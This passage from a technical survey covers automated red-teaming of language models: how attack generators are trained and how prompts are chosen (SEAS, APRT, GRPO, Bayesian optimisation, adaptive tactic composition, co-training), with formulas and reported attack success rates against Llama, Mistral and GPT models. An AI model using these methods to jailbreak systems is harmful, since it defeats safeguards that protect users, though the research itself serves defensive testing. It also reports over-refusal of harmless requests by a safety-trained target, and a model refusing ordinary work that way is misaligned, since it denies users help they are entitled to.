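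Favoring difficult prompts is reasonable because the generator has little left to learn from prompts on which it always succeeds, and a rare success may reveal a weakness it has not yet exploited. But a rare success may also be luck. If all ten versions of a prompt have a true success rate of 10%, the one that worked is no better than the other nine, and the generator learns nothing from copying it. Repeating the successful version a few times would help tell these cases apart, but would require more queries.

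Jiang and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it with their version of MART's rule, which adds every successful attack until the training set is full. They conclude that active learning is "integral to the effectiveness" of automated red teaming. They present the comparison in a chart and give no numbers for it in the text.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because APRT's rule both gives priority to rare successes and takes at most one example per group. The MART-style rule can take ten near-identical examples from one easy prompt, so a few such prompts could fill the size-limited set. Some of APRT's advantage might therefore come from removing near-duplicates. A useful control would take one random success from every group that had any. Since only the selection rule came from MART, the result is weak evidence about MART as a whole, which also uses paired prompts and retrains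 the target.

The full method worked well against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with safety training. After several rounds, 56% of 520 test requests drew replies that the reward models scored as both unsafe and helpful. Against Llama 2, progress stopped after one round. These results reflect the whole system, so they can't be credited to the selection rule.

### Learning from failures too

MART and APRT both discard failed attempts when they retrain the generator, which is wasteful because the generator can learn from how a failed attempt differs from a successful one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can use both. It trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, raising the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. Developers mostly use it to train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. For an attack generator, the better output is the attack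 that worked.

Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, trained a generator this way. Let $s$ be a seed (the input that prompts the generator), $a^+$ an attack from that seed that worked, and $a^-$ one that failed. Let $\pi$ be the generator in training and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the generator from the previous round. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^- \mid s)}\right)\right],$$

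where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the successful attack and halves that of the failed one, the logs differ by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.63. Only the difference counts. The successful attack can even become less likely, as long as the failed one becomes less likely faster.

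Both models in SEAS began as Llama-3-8B without safety training. Each round used 5,000 seeds, each made of three dataset prompts of the same type. The generator wrote five attacks per seed, and the target answered each attack five times. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, labeled the resulting 125,000 replies. The team used the labeled replies to build about 4,800 training pairs for the generator. The target trained on separate pairs, each containing a safe reply and a harmful reply to the same attack.

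Diao and colleagues then ran every version of the generator against every version of the target. The number after each model's name shows how many rounds of training it had completed.

| Attack success rate (%) | Target 0 | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 0 | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Generator 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| Generator 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
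| Generator 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

Each column holds the target fixed, so the table shows the generator's own progress, unlike MART's round-by-round rates. Against Target 3, the success rate rises from 3.1% to 74.0%. Generator 3 had trained only on attacks against earlier targets, so it could not have memorised what worked on Target 3. The table doesn't show how much the failed attacks contributed, because a generator trained only on the successes might also have improved.

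SEAS also left its target safer than MART did. After two rounds, the SEAS target failed on 11% of Diao and colleagues' own test set, compared with 33% for the MART target. This is weak evidence for training the generator on preference pairs, because SEAS also changes how the target is trained. The comparison also used the version of MART that shows the generator three example prompts, which Ge and colleagues had found less effective than the version that shows one.

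Preference pairs bring in a selection rule of their own. A seed can only supply a pair if some of its attacks worked and others failed. In the ten-attempt example, the prompts with zero and ten successes supply none. The prompt with one success allows $1 \times 9 = 9$ pairs and the prompt with five allows $5 \times 5 = 25$. In general, $k$ successes in $n$ attempts allow

$$k(n-k) = n^2\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

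pairs, where $\hat p = k/n$ is the observed success rate. That is the estimated outcome variance times a constant. So a loop that trains on every possible pair weights its prompts by outcome variance, even if nobody calculates it. A loop that takes one pair per seed gives the two prompts equal weight. SEAS's 4,800 pairs from 5,000 seeds come to just under one per seed.

Pairs don't strictly require a success. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, used a dataset in which each prompt comes with a reply that people preferred, $y_{\text{good}}$, and one that they didn't, $y_{\text{bad}}$. Their generator writes eight versions of each prompt. For each version $x'$, they measure how likely the target is to produce the bad reply compared with the good one:

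$$R(x') = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{target}}(y_{\text{good}} \mid x')} - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{good}} \mid x')}.$$

The highest- and lowest-scoring versions form the pair. The second term subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the same ratio computed with a reference model, which is the target as it was before this training. This rewards versions that exploit weaknesses specific to the current target.

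Suppose the bad reply is a thousandth as likely as the good one under one version of a prompt and a hundred-thousandth as likely under another. With $\alpha = 0$, their scores are −6.9 and −11.5. The first version scores higher, although both would probably draw a safe reply. Every prompt therefore gives the generator something to learn from, and the loop needs neither a judge nor any replies from the target. But it does need the target's probabilities, which testers using a commercial service often can't get. The score also covers only two fixed replies, and the target might fail in some other way.

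Wang and colleagues compared their method with a version whose generator never trained. They measured how well the resulting targets resisted attacks from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attack methods.

| Attack success rate (%) | Mistral-7B, fixed generator | Mistral-7B, trained generator | Llama-3-8B, fixed generator | Llama-3-8B, trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
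| Direct requests | 31.25 | 11.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Rewritten by another model | 30.50 | 16.00 | 12.75 | 11.00 |
| Rewritten, with examples of successful attacks | 37.50 | 23.75 | 13.75 | 6.25 |
| Gradient-based search | 55.00 | 41.25 | 13.75 | 13.75 |

Training the generator made a large difference for Mistral-7B and a much smaller one for Llama-3-8B, which was already safer. These are measurements of the target, so they are only indirect evidence about the generator. The safer Mistral model also refused 41% of the harmless requests in a test set designed to detect over-refusal, up from 20%.

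The best value of $\alpha$ is uncertain, partly because the test had only 60 prompts. GPT-4o preferred the trained target's reply to the original model's on safety grounds 83% of the time with $\alpha = 0.2$, 72% with $\alpha = 0.1$, and 75% with $\alpha = 0$. The gap between $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ is about seven prompts, and the gap between $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0$ is about five. The scores also rise and fall as $\alpha$ increases, and some of that variation is likely to be noise.

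### Comparing attempts within a group

Reinforcement learning can use successes and failures together without forming pairs. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that developers often use to train reasoning models, the generator makes $n$ attempts at one starting prompt. Attempt $j$ gets a reward $r_j$, here 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The method then compares each reward with the group's average $\bar r$:

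$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\text{standard deviation of } r_1, \dots, r_n}.$$

This number is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all attempts succeed. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

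In the ten-attempt example, the prompts with zero and ten successes again drop out. For the prompt with one success, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the success gets an advantage of 3 and each failure gets −0.33. For the prompt with five successes, the advantages are 1 and −1. The absolute values of the advantages add up to 6 for the first prompt and 10 for the second, the same ratio as their standard deviations. Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation. The totals are then 1.8 and 5, the same ratio as the outcome variances.

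Group-relative training therefore selects uncertain cases without ranking the prompts. Prompts whose attempts all succeed or all fail contribute nothing, and evenly balanced ones contribute most. Uncertainty here means variance in outcomes rather than model uncertainty, and it is known only after all the attempts have been run. Like APRT, though to a lesser degree, the method also favors difficult cases, because the lone success, with its advantage of 3, moves the generator more than any single attempt at the balanced prompt.

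If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group contains both a success and a failure with probability

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The formula gives the same answer for $p$ and $1-p$, so a generator that succeeds 99% of the time gets a usable signal from only 15% of its 16-attempt groups, the same share as one that succeeds 1% of the time. The lack of signal is a serious problem at 1%, but a tester who wants failures might be content to stop at 99%.

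### Starting against a strong target

Suppose the shop's bot is well defended and each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. A thousand groups of 16 attempts take 16,000 queries, and about 16 of those groups will contain a success, nearly always just one. The generator needs successes to improve but will get few of them until it has improved, a problem machine-learning researchers call a cold start.

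MART had a milder form of this problem by its fourth round, when only about 10% of the generated prompts worked. Ge and colleagues stopped there because it had become hard to collect enough training data. If every prompt worked 10% of the time, group-relative training could probably continue, since 81% of 16-attempt groups would give a signal (see the table). But if a tenth of the prompts always worked and the rest never did, the average would be the same and no group would give a signal.

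Choosing more carefully among the successes doesn't help much here. At a success rate of 1%, only about one in 9,000 groups of ten attempts contains three or more successes, so an APRT-style threshold of 3 excludes almost nothing and amounts to keeping one success from each prompt that has any. Favouring difficult successes only makes a difference once some prompts are easy.

Larger groups help less than the table suggests. At a success rate of 1%, going from 16 attempts to 64 on one prompt raises the chance of a signal from 15% to 47%. But spreading the same 64 queries over four prompts, with 16 attempts each, would produce 0.59 usable groups on average, compared with 0.47 from the single prompt. So when signals are scarce, trying more prompts works better than trying each prompt more often, if there are enough different prompts.

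Most of these projects reduced the cold-start problem by giving the generator attacks to copy. MART used 1,700 warm-up prompts and SEAS used 16,000 training examples. For APRT, people rewrote requests by hand, and the team kept 300 rewrites that had worked against GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues started with an untrained generator, which they list as a limitation because it may have reduced early variety and slowed training. Human examples take labour to produce, and they also steer the generator towards weaknesses that people already know about.

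Another way to start is with a weak target. MART and SEAS both attacked models with little or no safety training. Jiang and colleagues object that MART's target was too easy, which is fair if the aim is to measure the generator's strength, but an easy target seems useful for training it. In SEAS, Generator 1, which had trained only on attacks against Target 0, succeeded against Target 1 59% of the time, compared with 16% for Generator 0, which had trained only on the example attacks. This is an easy test because Target 1 is closely related to Target 0. Diao and colleagues also report that the generator's success rate increased by 50.66% against Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger, safety-trained model that was not part of the loop.

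A graded score can also help, because it separates failed attempts that came close from those that did not. Perez and colleagues' reward, which rose with the judge's score, and Wang and colleagues' probability ratio are both graded. However, group-relative training can amplify small differences in a graded score. If half the attempts in a group score 0.010 and the other half 0.012, dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if half had failed completely and half had succeeded. If the small gap is only noise in the judge's score, the generator will train on that noise as strongly as it would on real successes. Leaving out the division keeps the update small, but then a real improvement of the same size also has little effect.

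## Which prompt should be tested next?

By the time the shop retrains its generator, it has already used queries and grading time on every reply. It can save both by choosing which messages to send. At two minutes per reply, grading the replies to all 600 messages would take 20 hours, while grading 200 would take under seven.

The surrogate that makes this choice can learn from the messages sent in earlier rounds, provided that similar messages tend to get similar results.

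### A prediction with an error bar

A Gaussian process is a surrogate model that gives each untested prompt a predicted score and an error bar, based on similar prompts already tested. The prediction is high and the error bar is narrow for a prompt close to one that worked. As the distance from every tested prompt grows, the prediction falls back to the overall average and the error bar widens.

Similarity usually comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The Gaussian process assumes that the scores of any set of prompts follow a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets how strongly two prompts' scores are correlated, with closer embeddings giving stronger correlation. *MALBO* (2025) describes the kernel as encoding prior beliefs about the function being modeled, such as how smooth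 it is. Those beliefs may be wrong for a chatbot's weaknesses.

The arithmetic is simple when there is only one tested prompt. Let $\mu$ be the average score before any testing, $s$ its standard deviation, $y$ the tested prompt's score, and $\rho$ its correlation with a new prompt. The new prompt then has

$$\text{mean} = \mu + \rho\,(y - \mu), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = s\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}.$$

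Suppose the shop's messages average 0.1 on a leak score from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and one message has just scored 0.9. A close variant with a correlation of 0.8 gets a prediction of 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.18. A message with a correlation of 0.2 gets a prediction of 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.29, which is little better than having no test result. If the tested message had scored 0 instead, the predictions would change but the standard deviations wouldn't, because they depend on which messages the shop has tested rather than on the scores.

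With many tested prompts, the same calculation uses matrices. Let $K$ hold the covariances among the tested prompts, $\mathbf{k}$ those between the new prompt $x$ and each tested one, and $\mathbf{y}$ the observed scores:

$$\text{mean}(x) = \mu + \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mu), \qquad \text{variance}(x) = s^2 - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

This treats a tested prompt's score as known exactly. If the bot answers partly at random, the shop should add a noise variance to the diagonal of $K$. The error bar then measures only model uncertainty.

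### Exploration and exploitation

Suppose the surrogate gives message A a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and message B a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20. On current evidence, A will probably do better, but B could turn out to be much better than A. The shop would also learn more about messages it has barely tested by sending B.

Exploitation means sending prompts that already look good, and exploration means sending prompts to find out whether something better exists. An acquisition function is a formula that trades these off. Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate, sends the prompt with the highest acquisition value, refits the surrogate, and repeats. Common acquisition functions rank A and B differently.

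| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean (greedy) | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| Largest standard deviation (pure uncertainty) | 0.05 | 0.20 | B |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.65 | 0.60 | A |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 0.70 | 0.80 | B |
| Expected improvement on a best score of 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.040 | A |
| Expected improvement on a best score of 0.7 | 0.0004 | 0.006 | B |
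| Thompson sampling | picked 83% of the time | picked 17% of the time | usually A |

Upper confidence bound rules add a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, and here the choice switches from A to B at a multiple of 1.33. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a prompt would beat the best score so far, counting a shortfall as zero. A will almost certainly beat 0.5 but has little chance of beating 0.7, while B has some chance. Thompson sampling draws one random score from each prompt's distribution and tests the prompt with the highest draw. With one A and ten independent candidates like B, one of the Bs would have the highest draw about four times in five, so a large pool of uncertain candidates makes Thompson sampling explore more.

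The right amount of exploration also depends on how many queries are left. If the shop tries B early and B scores well, it can use later queries to test similar messages. On the last of the 200 queries, the shop should send A if it only wants a high score, because it would have no queries left in which to use what it learned from B.

### Bayesian Red Teaming

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied this loop to chatbots in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. They wanted to find as many failures as possible with a fixed number of queries, without finding the same failure over and over. Their judge, a classifier, scores each reply from −1 to 1, and any score above zero counts as a failure.

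To measure repetition they use Self-BLEU. BLEU measures how many of a text's words and word pairs also occur in a set of reference texts, and Self-BLEU averages this over a collection, comparing each text with the others. A high value means repetitive prompts. If $f(u)$ is the judge's score for the target's reply to prompt $u$, and $T_n^+$ is the set of failures after $n$ queries, the next prompt should maximise

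$$f(u) - \lambda \,\text{Self-BLEU}\big(\{u\} \cup T_n^+\big).$$

Only the first term requires a query, so the Gaussian process predicts $f$. The program can compute the penalty from the text, so the penalty lowers the predicted mean without changing the error bar. The weight $\lambda$ rises by 1% after any step where the repetitiveness of the failures exceeds a set limit, and falls when it is well below that limit.

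The simpler version chooses prompts from a fixed pool:

1. Send 50 random prompts and fit the Gaussian process to their embeddings and scores.
2. Rank the untested prompts by expected improvement and keep the top 200.
3. Build a batch of ten from these, starting with the best and adding prompts whose scores the surrogate expects to be high in uncertainty and weakly correlated with each other.
4. Send the batch, judge the replies and refit.

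Inverting $K$ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tested prompts, so the surrogate trains on at most 1,000 past results, picked to be unlike each other. A run of 20,000 queries on one pool took three hours on a single graphics card.

Lee and colleagues changed the baseline used in expected improvement. The usual baseline, the best score so far, suits a search for a single best prompt, but they wanted many failures, so they cap past scores at zero when setting it. This makes the rule close to greedy once the surrogate predicts failures. If A and B had their means and standard deviations on this scale, their expected improvements over zero would be 0.60 and 0.40, the same as their means, and the rule would choose A. The standard deviation has more influence when most predictions are below zero.

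The second version can test prompts outside the pool by replacing up to three words of a prompt. Scoring every possible edit of every prompt would take too long, so it uses two Gaussian processes. One predicts the best score that editing a given prompt could reach, and picks which prompts to edit. The other predicts the score of each edited prompt and picks the edit.

Both versions can also use the judge's score for the prompt itself as an input, since offensive prompts tend to draw offensive replies. The correlation is modest, between 0.24 and 0.46 on the four pools measured.

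The table shows the percentage of 20,000 queries that made BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot, give an offensive reply. Language models wrote the queries in the first two pools, and the other three pools come from dialogue datasets.

| Method | Bloom (1 million prompts) | OPT-66B (500,000) | Empathetic Dialogues (63,000) | ConvAI2 (116,000) | Bot Adversarial Dialogue (63,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
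| Random choice | 0.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 25.2 |
| Gaussian process | 10.3 | 11.4 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 50.2 |
| Most offensive prompts first | 7.8 | 41.5 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 57.2 |
| Gaussian process with offensiveness score | 12.4 | 52.5 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 57.5 |
| Generator shown past successes | 7.4 | 33.4 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 28.6 |
| Generator fine-tuned on past successes | 12.0 | 41.9 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 52.6 |
| Gaussian process with editing | 39.1 | 70.8 | 41.3 | 44.0 | 65.2 |

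Some of the scores are low because the pools contain few prompts that work. If 1.1% of the ConvAI2 prompts work, the whole pool contains about 1,300 of them, so a method that only selects from the pool could score at most 6.4% on 20,000 queries. The Gaussian process found 860, about two-thirds of them, with a sixth of the queries needed to test the whole pool. Editing can exceed this limit because it creates new prompts.

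Sorting prompts by offensiveness, which involves no learning, beat the plain Gaussian process surrogate on three of the five pools. When the surrogate was also given the offensiveness score, it did much better than sorting on the two pools written by language models, but barely better on the other three. However, sorting depends on someone picking the right signal. With GPT-3 as the target and prompts from a toxicity dataset, the most toxic prompts did worse than random ones (24.0% against 34.1%), while the surrogate given the same toxicity score reached 59.1%, because the surrogate could learn from the results how the score related to failure.

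The two generator rows are versions of Perez and colleagues' methods. The comparison gives these versions an advantage because they used the target's replies to every prompt in the pool, which took up to a million extra queries that don't count towards the 20,000. But Lee and colleagues left out Perez and colleagues' most successful method, reinforcement learning.

The budget was 10,000 queries for GPT-3 and 5,000 for two chatbots built on GPT-3.5. On one of these chatbots, choosing at random from the Bot Adversarial Dialogue pool succeeded 10.7% of the time, the plain Gaussian process 40.4% and editing 64.2%. On the other, which has a sarcastic persona, editing succeeded 82.8% of the time, slightly less than sorting by offensiveness, at 85.4%. Even the smaller budget is 25 times the shop's 200, so these results are little evidence of how well a surrogate would do with only 200 tests.

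Offensive prompts account for part of the success. When the team removed them and required edited prompts to be inoffensive too, the best editing method's success rate on the Bloom pool fell from 41.2% to 15.6%, though the rate for random choice was only 0.6%. Some of the failures are also false alarms. Human raters agreed with 131 of the 224 failures that the classifier found in a sample of 500 edited prompts from ConvAI2. They agreed with an even smaller share for the generator methods, so classifier errors alone do not explain the gain over those methods.

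We can't tell from the experiments whether the error bars helped, because Lee and colleagues didn't compare expected improvement with sending the prompts that had the highest predicted scores. The comparison with random choice shows that learning from past results helps a lot, but not that exploring helps.

At a success rate of 0.8%, a random set of 50 prompts contains no successful ones about two-thirds of the time. The surrogate can still learn from such a set because the judge's scores are graded. With only yes-or-no labels, most runs on the Bloom pool would start with 50 identical results.

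### Choosing what goes into the generator's instructions

A selection rule can also act one step earlier, by choosing what the generator should write about. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) starts from a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics that people have used to get past safety training. Each trial combines one request with one or more tactics in an instruction, and the generator, Mixtral-8x7B, uses it to write an attack. An earlier method, WildTeaming, combines these texts at random. There are about 670 million ways to combine one request with one tactic, and over 8 trillion with two tactics.

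Scoring every combination is impossible, so each trial draws 500 at random. A small neural network, with 2,201 weights in the single-tactic version, predicts how likely each is to produce a successful attack. Its inputs are embeddings of the texts, each compressed from 768 numbers to ten. The program picks one combination by Thompson sampling, the generator writes the attack, the target answers, and a classifier judges the reply. The network then takes one training step on the accumulated results. The program never reuses a combination that has succeeded, so the network has to identify similar ones.

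The network has no built-in error bar, so the method estimates one from how much the candidate resembles past tests. A setting called $\lambda$ (unrelated to the repetition penalty above) controls how fast this error bar shrinks. In the simplest case, a network with a single weight and $m$ past tests just like the candidate, the variance is proportional to

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + m}.$$

Before any tests, the standard deviation is 1 for any $\lambda$. After ten tests, it falls to 0.30 with $\lambda = 1$ and to 0.03 with $\lambda = 0.01$. A low $\lambda$ therefore makes the learner settle sooner on what has worked.

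Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per target with a cautious learner ($\lambda = 1$) and an aggressive one ($\lambda = 0.1$ for Mistral-7B, 0.01 for the two Llama models). The number of different requests includes only those that led to at least one success.

| Target | Measure | Random combination | Cautious learner | Aggressive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Success rate | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
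| | Different requests | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Llama-3-70B | Success rate | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| | Different requests | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Success rate | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |
| | Different requests | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |

The aggressive learner has a much higher success rate than the cautious one, but the cautious learner succeeds with more different requests on every target. Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive learner had five times as many successes as random combination, but they came from only 1.2 times as many different requests. It used each successful request about four times on average, with different tactics. Its successful attacks were also more alike, with an average cosine similarity (1 for texts whose embeddings point the same way) of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for random combination and 0.27 for the cautious learner. Against Mistral-7B, its requests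 became steadily more alike during the run, while the cautious learner's did not.

A tester who needs to know which kinds of request get through would prefer the cautious learner, while one who needs many examples of a known weakness would prefer the aggressive one. Using more tactics per instruction partly avoids this choice. With three tactics per instruction, an aggressive learner against Mistral-7B still succeeded 5,414 times, covering 3,663 different requests.

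Changing $\lambda$ also changes how strongly training holds the network near its starting weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. But shrinking only the random draws had a similar effect, with a success rate of about 75% by the end of the run, compared with 78% for the low $\lambda$. Replacing Thompson sampling with an upper confidence bound also gave about 75%, so the amount of exploration seems to matter more than the formula that produces it. In these experiments, exploring less raised the success rate but reduced variety. Zymet and colleagues don't report results for a learner that never explores, which would have been the most useful comparison.

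After training on one target model, the learner ran for 5,000 trials on a different one without further training, and what it had learned carried over.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random combination | Cautious learner | Aggressive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 18.4% | 25.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 31.2% | 55.5% |

The cautious learner trained on Mistral-7B did better against Llama-3-70B than the one trained on Llama-3-70B itself (18.4% versus 15.5%), probably because the 15.5% includes early trials, before the learner had learned anything. If this result holds up, a team could train its selection rule on a model that costs almost nothing to query and save the expensive target for later. But training and testing used the same generator and judge, so some of what transferred may be information about which prompts this generator writes well.

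The method also succeeded on 93.4% of HarmBench's harmful requests against Llama-3-70B, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier method. But each request got up to 150 attempts, and if every attempt had the same chance of success, a rate of 1.8% per attempt would be enough to reach 93.4%. There is no random-combination result on this benchmark, so it isn't clear how much the learner contributed.

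Choosing which prompt to test next added little computing time. A run with Llama-3-70B as the target took 100 to 120 GPU-hours, mostly for the large models that write the prompts, answer them and judge the answers. Random combination took about as long.

### When similar prompts get different results

Both methods assume that prompts with similar embeddings get similar results. This is plausible when a target is weak on a whole subject, but less so when success depends on wording, because embeddings mainly capture what a text is about.

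Wording appears to matter a lot. Lee and colleagues' editing version turned many harmless exchanges into failures by changing three words or fewer, and Freenor and colleagues built their method around pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, also note that small changes to a prompt can change the output a lot. They searched directly in the space of word embeddings, which has 3,072 dimensions for a four-word prompt, too many for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Their version of it searches a box around the best prompt so far, doubling the box's width after a run of improvements and halving it after a run of failures. The surrogate then only has to be useful near that prompt, but the search no longer covers the whole space.

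A similarity measure does the most harm when it overestimates how similar a prompt is to one that failed. Suppose the shop sends a polite request for the discount code and the bot refuses. A near-copy with one changed phrase might work, but the surrogate gives it a low score and a narrow error bar, so neither a greedy rule nor an exploring one will pick it. Underestimating similarity does less harm. If two messages exploit the same weakness but are rated as unrelated, testing one just doesn't improve the surrogate's prediction for the other.

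The choice of embedding affects how fast a learner improves. Zymet and colleagues used sentence embeddings from a model trained to put texts with similar meanings close together. When they switched to embeddings from BERT, an older model without that training, the learner improved more slowly and ended with a lower success rate. Compressing each text to ten numbers also worked better than compressing it to fifty, probably because the network had fewer weights to fit. The BERT comparison shows that meaning predicts success to some extent, but not how many working attacks the learner missed because they resembled ones that had failed. The shop could estimate that number by sending a few randomly chosen low-ranked messages each round.

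Another option is to choose among labelled groups instead of using embeddings. *CART* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) uses Thompson sampling to choose which risk category to test next, after a first pass over all of them. One language model then writes the test and another judges the result. The adaptive tests found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts on every target with a baseline. But they also put the original prompts into new contexts, so the improvement can't be credited to the choice of category alone. A category average also can't be used to choose which message within the category to send.

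### Steering the generator and retraining it

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Zymet and colleagues retrain the model that writes the prompts, so their learners can only choose among prompts from a pool, an editing procedure or a fixed generator. Retraining changes which prompts are available, but the methods that do it use queries on whatever the generator writes, without selecting among its prompts.

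A generator could write many more messages than the shop can send, and a surrogate could pick which ones to send. The judged replies would then update both models. This might help most against a strong target, where retraining stalls because too few attempts succeed. On the Bloom pool, the plain Gaussian process raised the success rate from 0.8% to 10.3%. If selection produced the same increase in the generator's success rate, and the attempts were independent, the share of 16-attempt groups that group-relative training can use would rise from 12% to 82%.

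Joining them also creates problems. Group-relative training treats a group as a fair sample of what the generator writes, but a group picked by the surrogate isn't representative. If the surrogate wrongly gives low scores to a kind of message, the shop never sends it, the generator is never rewarded for it, and it may gradually disappear from the generator's output. Sending perhaps 50 of the 200 messages at random would limit this and also test the surrogate. Using the surrogate's predictions as rewards for unsent messages would save more queries, but the generator could then learn to write messages that the surrogate overrates.

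*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the combination. It used reinforcement learning to train ten small add-ons to Mistral-7B, each for a different style of attack, with a reward from a classifier that read only the prompt. During an attack, a rule chose among the ten based on the target's replies so far. Against GPT-4o, an upper confidence bound succeeded on the first attempt for 29.8% of requests and within ten attempts for 93.3%. A rule that picked the best style so far 90% of the time, and a random one otherwise, succeeded for 36.6% and 85.6%. That is the trade-off expected from more exploration, but against GPT-4o-mini the second rule did better on both measures. The rates are probably too high, because any reply without a known refusal phrase counted as a success. The target's replies affected only which add-on the rule chose and were not used to train the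 add-ons.

Yun and colleagues keep retraining the generator, but they don't predict which prompts will work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a trained attack generator could write the tests inside their loop, but they didn't try it. No published experiment seems to use a surrogate to choose queries and then retrain the generator on the results. A fair test would need four loops with the same number of queries to the target, combining either a fixed or a retrained generator with either random or surrogate selection. Adding a greedy surrogate, which ignores error bars, for each generator would show whether the error bars improve the results.

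## What changes when the target is retrained too?

A surrogate can only learn which messages work if the target stays the same for a while. Suppose the shop trains its bot every week to refuse the messages that leaked the code. A message that worked last week may then fail this week, so the earlier results go out of date. But the generator also stops getting reward for the weakness it exploited most reliably, which pushes it to find another.

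Co-training means retraining the generator and the target in turn or together. MART and SEAS do this mainly to make the target safer. Retraining the target can also help the search, because it makes the generator less likely to settle on one kind of attack.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Take a generator that trains by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from its starting model, as Perez and colleagues' did. Let $r(x)$ be the average probability of failure that the judge gives to the target's replies to prompt $x$, $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the starting model's probability of writing $x$, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The ideal generator for this objective writes $x$ with probability proportional to

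$$p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Yun and colleagues set $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write message A, which scores 0.9, and message B, which scores 0.4. The ideal generator then writes A about 148 times as often as B, since $e^{9-4} \approx 148$. If the shop trains its bot until A scores 0.05, the ideal generator writes B about 33 times as often as A, even without an explicit reward for variety.

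This assumes that the training fixes A and leaves B unchanged. If the bot only learns to refuse the exact wording of A, the generator can exploit the same weakness with new wording. If the bot learns to refuse nearly everything, it becomes very safe but useless to the shop's customers. Both scores also fall to about zero, so the generator has nothing left to learn from.

### Retraining one target in stages

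Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues' method, alternates between long stretches of generator training and short rounds of safety training for the target. The generator is Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and the four targets are chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The judge is Llama Guard 2, and its probability that a reply is harmful serves as the reward. A run goes like this:

1. The generator writes prompts of at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), the target answers, and the judge scores each reply.
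2. Each prompt and its score go into a replay buffer, a store of past attempts that the generator trains on. Prompts that score above a threshold also go into a permanent pool.
3. After 1,000 training steps, the target writes a refusal to every prompt in the pool, under an instruction to refuse. It then trains on the prompts and refusals without that instruction.
4. The generator returns to its starting weights, and the program empties the replay buffer.
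5. The new generator attacks the retrained target, and the cycle continues until step 5,000.
6. A final generator learns to imitate the whole pool. The team trains the final target on 1,024 of its prompts, apparently starting again from the original model.

Emptying the buffer makes sense because its scores came from a target that no longer exists. Resetting the generator helps for a similar reason, since a generator that has specialised in one weakness would otherwise keep writing the same attacks for some time after they stopped working. But a reset erases everything the generator has learned, so the pool is the only record of what earlier generators found. Training the final target on the whole pool at once also keeps the latest round from having too much influence.

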